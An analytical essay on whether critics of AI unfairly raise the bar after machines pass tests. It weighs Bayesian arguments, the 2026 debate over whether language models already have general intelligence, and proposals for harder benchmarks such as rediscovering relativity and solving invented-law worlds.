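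*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes experiments on whether learning about advances in AI changes which traits people consider essential to being human. First, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were on 20 traits. They saw a small gap on ten, including using logic, using language and remembering things, and a large gap on the other ten, including humour, morality and love. Then about 800 people read an article, half about advances in AI and half about trees, and rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the traits that machines seemed to lack than those who read about trees. Merely telling participants that AI was improving had the same effect. Including follow-up experiments, the studies involved just over 5,100 people.

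Neither Stanford's account nor the summary by Santoro and Monin gives the size of the effect, which may have been small. With 400 people in each group, a difference can be statistically significant even if a random reader of the AI article gives a higher rating than a random reader of the tree article only 54% of the time.

Santoro and Monin named their result the "AI effect", but it differs from the one McCorduck described, in which critics downgraded whatever a machine had just done. Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people who read about AI would rate logic and language as less essential to being human, but the participants only gave more weight to other things. The experiments therefore found no sign of the downgrading that AI researchers complain about.

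The studies also asked people what makes someone human, not whether a test result is evidence of reasoning, and were done before ChatGPT made language models familiar. A later experiment had more mixed results. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) reports that thinking of language models as humanlike enhanced people's perception of their own minds but made other people's minds seem less unique.

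AI researchers may well share this defensiveness, but a defensive person can still make a correct objection.

### How a pass can weaken a test

When a machine passes a test by a route nobody had considered, everyone learns that the test is easier to pass without the ability it was meant to measure than they had thought. By the probability rule, the test becomes weaker evidence of that ability, for optimists and sceptics alike. Giving it the same weight as before would mean ignoring this new information.

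*Summits and Goalposts*, an essay by a university teacher, compares AI to the dye that makes organs show up on a scan. In a class on friendship with chatbots, a student with online-only friends realized they had always assumed they would meet these friends if one of them travelled nearby. That expectation had been part of the friendships, but the student noticed it only when comparing the friends with a chatbot, which can't meet anyone. Similarly, a machine that passes a test of understanding may make people notice a requirement they had taken for granted.

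Some researchers have raised the standard to give the field a more ambitious aim, not to protect human pride. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Mitchell traces the popularity of the term "artificial general intelligence" to computer scientists of the late 1990s and early 2000s. They were frustrated that colleagues were training computers for single tasks, as IBM had done with Deep Blue.

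Critics can overlook that when systems without an ability often pass a test, failing it is also weaker evidence that a system lacks the ability. In the invented example used earlier, an observer who puts the chance that a system reasons at 20% should lower it to 5% if the system fails the original test, but only to 11% once near copies of the questions turn up in the training data. A critic who dismisses a test because one model passed it should therefore also give less weight to other models' failures on it.

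### Why some passes have to count

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, published in November 2025, begins with a friend of the writer who thought most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. He is probably right about their first impression. But they had only had fluent conversations with other people, so they would have assumed that a fluent machine had people's other abilities too. After using the AI for a month, they might have changed their minds for good reasons.

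The accumulated record of passes gives a stronger argument. Suppose an observer thinks every test has a 50% chance of containing an unnoticed shortcut, which would let a system that doesn't reason pass as often as one that does. In the invented example, such a system would then pass with probability 0.45 on average (halfway between 0.8 and 0.1), and the likelihood ratio would fall from 8 to about 1.8. One pass would raise the observer's estimate that the system reasons only from 20% to 31%, but five passes on independent tests would raise it to 82%.

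A critic can reasonably doubt any one of those passes, but someone who is still at 20% after all five must think that nearly every test has a shortcut, or that the five weren't independent. The second reply is often good, since a model trained on most of the internet may find the same kind of shortcut in every test. The critic would then need to say which tests can't be passed with that kind of shortcut.

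If failing a test should lower someone's estimate that a model has human-level general intelligence, passing it must raise that estimate at least a little. Otherwise, they could expect to become more sceptical just by running the test. Some critics overlook this. Read literally, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this mistake. It calls the low score "clear evidence" that leading models fall far short of human-level general intelligence, but adds that a human-level score wouldn't be evidence that a model had it.

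A pass and a failure don't have to change the estimate that a system has human-level intelligence by the same amount. If a system with human-level intelligence would pass 99% of the time and any other system 50% of the time, a pass should raise the estimate from 20% to 33%, while a failure should cut it from 20% to 0.5%. The post would be right if it meant only that passing is much weaker evidence than failing.

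### The claim that human-level intelligence is already here

The most prominent recent argument against raising the standard appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, argued that language models already have general intelligence by any reasonable standard.

The comment starts from people, whom everyone accepts as generally intelligent. According to Johnson, who wrote about it for the University of California, it then rules out any requirement that individual people don't meet. General intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since nobody has either. It also can't require a human kind of brain, or abilities that no person has.

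Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three levels. The first includes literacy and ordinary conversation, the second includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the third consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They argued that the best models had reached the first two levels and that few people ever reach the third.

They answer most objections by applying them to people. They compare models' confident falsehoods to people's false memories. They answer the objection that models have no bodies by pointing out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Models also need far more examples than children do, but they argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year.

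*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, drew sharp replies from readers. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. But when critics point out that some of those tasks involve moving about in the world, Chen and colleagues call that requirement a human-centred bias. Their own definition is human-centred, so they would need to explain why it leaves those tasks out.

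The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the idea that a fair observer must draw the same conclusion from the same behaviour. In a grocery store, he wrote, a quick look is enough to tell that a piece of fruit was grown. It would no longer be enough if people had worked hard to make imitation fruit and some of it might be on the shelf. Similarly, knowing that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text is relevant to what we can conclude from its text.

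This is a good reply to Chen and colleagues, but it leaves much of their argument unanswered. Fairness requires the same ability of people and machines, but testers can reasonably ask a machine for more evidence of that ability. They can't reasonably ask it for abilities that people don't need.

Maudlin went further. Asked whether any performance could persuade him that a system was intelligent, he answered, "No, of course not." He pointed to a lookup table like Block's, and added that language models had shown that an unintelligent system doesn't have to be enormous to perform well. The second point assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, also locates the disagreement here, tracing the *Nature* claim to functionalism, the theory that a mental state depends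 on what it does, not what it is made of.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus rely less on philosophy in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describing an experiment in which language models and people judged the reliability of news sources. The two groups often gave the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models still answered confidently. This is a better objection than simply saying that models work differently from people, because here the difference in method had a practical consequence.

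*Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the question more than the answer, and accuses Chen and colleagues of using "general intelligence" and "AGI" interchangeably. The two terms do call for different tests, because a person can be generally intelligent without being able to do most jobs, but many people expect an AGI to be able to do them.

### Four checks on a revision

A reader who wants to know whether a critic is correcting a bad test or avoiding an unwelcome result can ask four questions:

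- Did anyone point out the flaw before a machine passed?
- Has the critic shown that this system used the shortcut?
- Would the same objection disqualify people?
- Has the critic named a new standard, and do they accept the result when a machine meets it?

Warning of a test's flaws before AI passes it guards against excuses that critics invent afterward. But testers often find real flaws late. OpenAI discovered only in its 2026 audit that models had memorized fixes from a programming benchmark, and the finding was still valid. If nobody warned of a shortcut beforehand, the critic needs better evidence that the models used it.

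A critic who discounts a machine's pass is applying a double standard only if they ignore the same reason when a person passes. If a multiple-choice exam can be passed by guessing, the flaw is in the test, so a human pass is worth less too, and a critic who discounts both is being consistent.

For the last check, *Summits and Goalposts* borrows a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, followers of Newton proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. An astronomer looked there and found Neptune. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe also changed their theory to fit the planets, by adding circles to the orbits, but this led to no new discoveries. Lakatos called the first kind of research programme progressive and the second degenerating.

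By this measure, the essay counts the ARC series as progressive, because each new version comes with a definite account of what AI still lacks and a way to measure it. That seems right, though a low first score on a new version doesn't confirm much, since designers can nearly always find something that current models do badly. Designers would make a riskier prediction by stating which later results would show that AI had gained the missing ability. The ARC Prize Foundation partly did this when it said that beating the third version would require matching people's action efficiency, and it published Astra's score when Astra did so.

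### A justified revision and an unjustified one

Researchers were justified in downgrading Turing's conversation game after GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025, because there had been warning of its weakness since 1966. Bender argues that Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA had shown by then that the game requires only the ability to simulate conversation. The program played a therapist who mostly returns the patient's statements as questions, so it needed almost no knowledge of the world.

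The 2025 Turing test trial showed that a model can seem more human without reasoning better, because the same model did far better when it adopted a shy teenager's manner. It is fair to object that passing this test shows little reasoning, because a person who seems human in a five-minute chat hasn't shown much either.

The revision does less well on the last check, because critics have suggested longer conversations and expert interrogators but have never agreed on a pass mark. If a model someday withstands a day of expert questioning, some critics may realize they wanted something else. That would be a reason to distrust their next objection, but not a reason to return to the five-minute game.

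Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, sets a standard that is much harder to defend. Vannacci argues that nobody fully understands how human minds work, whereas engineers know that language models statistically predict the next token. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain the models' behaviour, so there is no need to credit them with understanding. Showing that a machine had general intelligence would require evidence that its known mechanism couldn't fully account for what it does.

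No machine could meet this standard, because everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. It would also disqualify people as soon as neuroscientists explained the brain. Vannacci anticipates this objection by arguing that the concept of intelligence comes from the human case, but that makes humans intelligent by definition and leaves nothing to test.

The letter also doesn't identify a shortcut. Next-token prediction produced the wrong answer to the kiwi problem, but it also produces correct proofs, so it can't by itself explain the difference. The objection does pass the first check, since people in the field were already joking in 1982 that nothing they understood could be AI, but its age doesn't make it a good objection.

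Vannacci's idea could be turned into a fair test. A critic could name a task that a system couldn't do if it only repeated patterns from its training data, and agree to change their mind if a model did it. The model would still work by statistical prediction, but the result could count against the claim that such prediction produces only repetition.

Many objections are only partly sound. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus gave two reasons to discount AI's best-known mathematical successes, which were isolated Erdős problems when they wrote their reply. The first was that some Erdős problems are open because they are obscure, not because they are deep. That was true, but the objection stopped applying in November 2026, because nobody can say the same of the Riemann hypothesis. The second was that the models had mainly searched and recombined existing techniques. Human mathematicians also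 do a great deal of that, so anyone making this objection needs to explain how much recombination is too much.

### Lowering the standard

Enthusiasts can also change a standard. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, remarked that some people now "set the AGI bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass it". Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, compared this to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. He expects an AGI to be as reliable as a calculator. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, and nobody would buy a calculator that was only slightly better.

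Marcus's standard is sensible for a product, but as a condition for intelligence it fails the third check because it would exclude nearly everyone. Legg's earlier work complicates the charge, however. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take the original meaning of AGI partly from a 2007 paper by Legg and Marcus Hutter, which defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. They think models still fall short of that definition and that others have replaced it with benchmark scores. So each side accuses the other of abandoning the original standard.

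Both sides also blame commercial interests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that looser definitions spread as the incentives for companies grew. Chen and colleagues say that industry leaders demand perfect reliability and instant learning, which are useful in business but exceed what people ask of one another. Both could be right, since companies want reliable tools and also gain from announcing that they have built AGI.

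The clearest recent case of a looser standard is OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to believe that the AGI era had begun, and that people might look back on Astra as its start. The company's Charter, its statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

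*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) lists several competing definitions of AGI. The table compares three of them with the results that OpenAI and ARC Prize published.

| Definition of AGI | Who uses it | What Astra's results showed |
|---|---|---|
| The full range of human cognitive abilities, at a fairly even level | Demis Hassabis | Success on several kinds of task, but no test of the full range |
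| Learning new skills as efficiently as people do | ARC Prize | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, in one kind of game |
| Doing most economically valuable work better than people | OpenAI's Charter | 72.6% on a test of using a computer |

An EconoTimes article of October 2026 notes that OpenAI's announcement gave no score on GDPval, which covers work in 44 occupations and so comes closer to the Charter's definition. Astra did make real progress on computer use. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 65.7% and needed about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. But OpenAI gave the most prominence to ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning new games, which is weak evidence of ability to do most paid work.

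Brockman didn't claim that Astra met the Charter's definition. Bauschard reads his remark as a claim about history and compares it to saying that the smartphone era began with the first smartphone, long before phones had all their present features. That is a fair reading, but it makes the claim very hard to refute, because even if Astra's successors take twenty years to transform the economy, Brockman can say that the era began slowly.

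The term "AGI" became easier for OpenAI to use once it no longer had consequences in the company's contract with Microsoft. Before that, OpenAI had a practical reason to be precise, because Microsoft's special access to its technology depended partly on when OpenAI reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of experts would verify any declaration that it had. According to Bauschard, by the time of Astra's launch Brockman acknowledged that the contractual trigger no longer existed, and he described AGI as more of a mission or a spiritual concept.

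The Charter's definition may be worth replacing. No individual person outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, so by the third check the definition is too strict for a human-level system. OpenAI could drop it for that reason, as long as it published the replacement before it knew how its next model would score.

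## Tests that could still impress researchers

Anyone who rejects an old test should propose a new one, but the easiest kind to write no longer works. In a May 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham wrote that classic reasoning benchmarks use only text, take an expert several hours at most, have answers that are easy to mark, and stay within what human experts can do. He considers this design obsolete and advises designers to give up at least one of the four features.

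The easiest way to make a test harder for AI is to add pictures. At a staff retreat, the Epoch team laid out and labelled the pieces of some IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the manual, and asked in which step each piece first appears. The best models got about 40% right, while a person can probably do this in well under half an hour. But a pass would mainly show that a model can match objects to drawings. Making the text longer is another option, but it may not keep a test hard for long. On GraphWalks, a test of keeping track of information across a very long text, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored below 40%.

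### Rediscovering general relativity

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911, then testing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would consider a system that succeeded to be AGI.

General relativity explains gravity as a curving of space and time. A system trained only on material up to 1911 couldn't recite the theory, and guessing would hardly ever produce the right equations. Physicists could also check the answer against a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured by then but couldn't explain. A clean pass would therefore be very strong evidence of reasoning, though the system would have a head start, because Einstein had already published special relativity and the principle that nobody in a small closed room can tell gravity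 from acceleration.

A clean pass would also prove Zahavy (2026) wrong. His paper, *LLMs can’t jump*, uses the same episode to argue that language models can't make such discoveries. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. Einstein had too few data for induction, and he couldn't deduce his axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, concludes that a language model could plausibly have proved the theorems but is "structurally incapable" of proposing the premises. The history supports his view that discovery takes more than induction and deduction, but it doesn't show that a model trained to predict text can't learn to propose explanations.

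So far, later text has leaked into the training data and spoiled these attempts. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a language model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on English text from before 1931. Their filter missed some later material, so a smaller early version contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter model contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in because some documents are misdated and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) also lists library stamps, donors' notes and web addresses as sources of leakage.

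Most leaked text is harmless, but a few pages are enough to explain the main ideas of relativity. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a collection of 3.1 billion words of pre-1918 Polish text, reports that known leaks make up 0.04 to 0.38% of the data. If they make up a similar share of the words, they total about 1.2 to 12 million words.

Old text is already scarce, and stricter filtering would leave even less to learn from. Levine's team trained on 260 billion tokens and hopes to collect over a trillion, which it estimates is enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would reduce that supply. The text also has to be transcribed from scanned paper. With the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary automatic transcriptions performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple clean-up raised this to 70%. Modern AI transcribers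 misread fewer words but sometimes insert modern facts.

The models most likely to derive relativity have therefore been trained on many explanations of it, and models that haven't are so weak that their failures are poor evidence about language models in general. When Levine's team gave its models trained on old text some example computer programs and asked for new ones, every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, a model wrote a program to decode a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus.

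The independent researcher Michael Hla tried something close to Hassabis's test with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that Hla gave the model descriptions of physical observations, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One output described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. The model mostly failed, producing text that imitated the language of old physics but didn't show how the phenomena fit together.

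Even the good answer is weak evidence, because only a reader who already knows about light quanta would pick it out from the failures. Hla also gave the model a central step towards general relativity by supplying Einstein's elevator thought experiment, which illustrates the equivalence of gravity and acceleration.

Training can contain hints as well. According to Hla's model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model had seen some text from after 1900. Training for a cleaner version ends with a reinforcement learning stage called "discovery RL". If the rewards depended on how close an answer came to the known theory, they also guided the model toward it.

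*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a smaller experiment on a similar question, about Copernicus. A model with 110 million parameters was trained on texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. It sometimes produced phrases close to the idea of a moving Earth but couldn't sustain an argument for one. A model that small has trouble sustaining any argument, so this failure is hardly informative.

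### Disguised and recent discoveries

Disguising a famous discovery would let testers use the strongest models. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how hard it is to make a good disguise. The researchers gave an openly available model two rival theories from each of three real scientific episodes and two invented ones. The model had to say which theory reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's did when it replaced Lorentz's aether. It was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% with new ones, where guessing would give 50%. But even with new names it got the relativity episode right every time, because it could recognize one formula after its letters were changed.

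The researchers took the overall drop as a sign that the model needed to recognize the episode. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on the made-up episodes, which the model can't have read about. The names evidently carried useful meaning, so disguising them can also remove information that a scientist of the time would have had.

Testers can instead check whether a model can make discoveries that people made after its training data ended. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) did this with new materials and changes to DNA in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They counted a discovery only if the model produced exactly the right chemical formula or DNA sequence. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared there only once, possibly because such data taught them to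 expect many facts they hadn't seen.

A model can't have memorized these answers, but it can still find some by trying plausible variations. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore relate discoveries to false proposals:

expected discoveries / expected false proposals = γ / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the average chance that one of the model's plausible new proposals is true. If γ is 0.2, the model will make, on average, four false proposals for every discovery. A company that announced only the discoveries would make guesswork look like insight. Even if the company reported every failure, finding another material of a familiar type would be a much smaller achievement than finding a new theory of gravity.

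### An idea that experts adopt

New theories often need new concepts, and one of nine questions Epoch AI hopes benchmarks will answer is whether AI can come up with new ideas. In August 2026 the group's impression was that AI's mathematical insights were all of a kind that people regularly have. But according to 张, the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called AI's May 2026 refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture a real conceptual advance. His reason was that the AI had introduced some small new abstractions instead of relying on brute-force search, though it also combined ideas from the existing literature.

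Accurate prediction doesn't show that an AI has found a concept. In July, Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model came up with a different incorrect law for each one. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, see a similar weakness in the best-known AI contributions to physics. Early programs searched for explicit equations, but recent successes such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can be very accurate without offering a clear theory.

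Novelty is a weak measure because a short program can combine known mathematical properties into thousands of definitions that nobody has written down before, a few of which may be useful. Whether experts adopt an idea is a better measure, but they may adopt it because a famous company announced it, or ignore it because a machine produced it.

Researchers could remove these influences with a blind trial (the numbers are invented). An AI system generates concepts in some branch of mathematics and submits the 20 it ranks highest. Specialists contribute 20 from their unpublished work, and a simple program assembles another 20 at random. Referees replace any that already exist under another name, and then an editor rewrites all 60 in the same one-page format.

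Each concept goes to five mathematicians, who don't know where it came from and are free to ignore it. Six months later, they report whether they have used it in their own proofs. The AI passes if the mathematicians used its concepts at least as often as the specialists' and far more often than the random ones.

A pass would rule out random combination and the influence of a famous name as explanations. It would also show that the AI has some judgement, since it had to choose its 20 best ideas. But the trial could measure only how useful a concept is within months. Some concepts take decades to prove useful, and by then everyone knows who proposed them.

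### Paid work and research

Tests of open-ended work are hard to grade. In the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, AI agents attempt real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Burnham explained on Epoch AI's podcast that human graders see the client's instructions, the human work that the client accepted, and the AI's version, then decide whether the AI's version would probably have satisfied the client too. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

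A high score would be hard to explain by exam technique or one narrow skill, because the projects vary so much. But graders could accept work that only looks right. Most projects produce images or other media, and Burnham described the grading as something like a visual first impression. That was enough to catch the failure when an agent asked for the Superman logo delivered an unrecognizable blob. When most of the work looks professional, a hurried grader might accept an attractive floor plan that has no door to the bathroom. Each project also comes with complete instructions, so the agent doesn't have to work out what an undecided client wants.

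Epoch AI applied a stricter standard in November 2026, when it tested six recent models on its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, including Fable 5.2, which averaged 82%, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so reviewing their own work would probably not have helped much.

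It would be difficult to pass such a test with plausible but useless reports, because the judges do the same work themselves and know what such reports look like. They may also judge a system too harshly if it could replace them. Mixing the AI's reports with human ones and hiding who wrote which would guard against this bias.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates one research skill, choosing experiments. A model designs experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and draws the conclusions, but a fixed coding agent runs them, so a model can't do better just by being a better programmer. Claude Opus 5.5 used compute for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which suggests that they matched the best experts around mid-2026.

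The figure covers only the computing the experiments used, so a model might reach it partly by thinking for much longer than the experts did. The model may also have read about similar experiments, since AI research is one of the best-documented subjects on the internet. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't judge which experiments are worth trying. Models did worse on Epoch AI's research tasks, perhaps because they get feedback from an experiment but not on which of their findings a reader will care about.

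### Judges who already do the job

Burnham recommends using the systems people already have for judging one another's work. His main example is the mathematical olympiad, to which Google submitted its 2025 proofs anonymously. Two judges mark every solution and then defend their marks in discussion. They follow detailed guidelines, which they revise as unexpected answers come in. Burnham suggests that AI could also enter short-story contests, submit articles to law reviews, or compete for best-paper awards at conferences. Tom Adamczewski suggested on the podcast that academic referees could spend 5 or 10% of their reviewing time on AI papers, perhaps with AI companies paying them well.

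The easiest way to succeed is to enter many times. If a journal mistakenly accepts 5% of worthless papers, someone who submits 50 has a 92% chance of getting at least one published (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A fair trial would allow one entry per contest, require the system to choose it without human help, and publish the rejections as well as the successes.

A win would show different things in different contests. Olympiad judges check every step of an argument on a new problem, so recall and lucky guesses can't earn many marks. Winning a story prize is better evidence of style than of reasoning. Scientific journal referees judge whether a result is important, but they seldom repeat the experiments, so an invented result could get past them. AI systems have done best where judges can check the whole answer, as at the olympiad and in First Proof.

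### Easy questions and repeated games

The trick questions in SimpleBench need no expertise. In an invented example, a waiter is carrying six full bowls of soup on a tray. He turns the tray upside down to read the label underneath, turns it back and walks to a table for two. How many bowls are on the tray when he gets there? The answer is zero, because the bowls fell off when he turned the tray over, but a system that treats the question as arithmetic may answer six or four.

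The leading models were close to the average human score by May 2026. A pass would show that models no longer fall for most such traps, but developers can train a model to suspect a trick in every question. To catch this, testers could pair each question with a version that has no trick, such as one in which the waiter only glances at the label and the answer really is six.

Burnham doubts that the remaining lapses matter much in practice, because he expects models to catch such mistakes during longer work. He thinks these tests are mainly useful for deflating claims that AI is infallible. A pass would therefore impress few researchers, though they could still learn something from a strange failure.

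Long series of games look more promising because they test whether a model learns from experience. In EBR-bench, a benchmark from Epoch AI, a model repeatedly plays a long, complicated board game. In August 2026, Epoch AI reported that models weren't bad at the game to begin with but improved little or not at all with practice, whereas people do get better. Whether models can learn this way also matters for safety, because tests before release can't show the limits of what a model will be able to do if it can keep improving afterward.

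A rising score alone wouldn't prove learning, since the later games might be easier. Testers could run two copies of a model on the same games, letting one keep its notes and making the other start afresh each time. If the first copy scores 75 in the twentieth game and the second scores 60, the notes added 15 points. The model would have to write the notes itself, because advice from the harness's designers could produce the same gap. Testers would also need an unpublished game, so that the model couldn't have learned a strategy guide for it in training.

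### A complete test

The 1911 test is hard to run because every strong model has been trained on text about relativity. Researchers could test the strongest models and still rule out recall by using simulated worlds with newly invented laws. In one such world, discs might repel each other more strongly the more often they had collided. Each disc would then carry a hidden count that no instrument shows, and a player would have to think of it to explain the motion. The following test uses such worlds, and all its details are invented.

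1. Ten teams of scientists work separately and in secret, and each builds three worlds. Some worlds contain moving objects, and others contain chemicals, animal populations or traders. In 24 of the 30 worlds, events depend on a hidden quantity that no textbook describes. The other six follow textbook laws, to catch systems that always announce something new.
2. Three pairs of doctoral students try each world for two days, with ordinary software but no AI. The teams replace any world that no pair solves, and any that people can predict without a theory.
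3. The AI system receives a list of instruments but no hint about what needs explaining. It may run 200 experiments in each world, the same number as the students, and spend up to $500. It may keep notes and write programs. It gets one attempt without human help, and the organizers publish the full record and the cost.
4. The system writes a theory of at most 500 words, plus formulas. A scientist who has never seen the world uses the theory to predict 20 new experiments, choosing among four possible outcomes each time. Some of the theories come from the students, and the scientist doesn't know which.

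A theory solves a world if the scientist gets at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, which someone guessing would do less than once in a million tries. Because a person has to use the theory, a system can't pass with a program that predicts well but explains nothing.

To pass the whole test, the system has to solve at least 24 worlds, including at least one from each team. It also has to solve a larger share than the average pair of students. A system that could only apply textbook laws would solve about six. A system that typically solved 60% of such worlds would reach 24 less than 2% of the time, while one that typically solved 90% would reach it about 97% of the time.

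A developer could still train a system on thousands of made-up worlds, as OpenAI may have done with games before ARC-AGI-3. This would help less because the teams work separately and in different fields. The training would also teach the system most of what the test is meant to measure, as with olympiad proofs.

If the system failed, nobody could blame weak models or missing tools, and the students would have shown that every world was solvable. A pass would justify concluding that, in a small world with fixed laws, the system can choose its own experiments, form a concept it didn't have before, and explain it well enough for people to use. It wouldn't show that the system could do an employee's job, cope with broken instruments, or decide which real problem deserves ten years of work.
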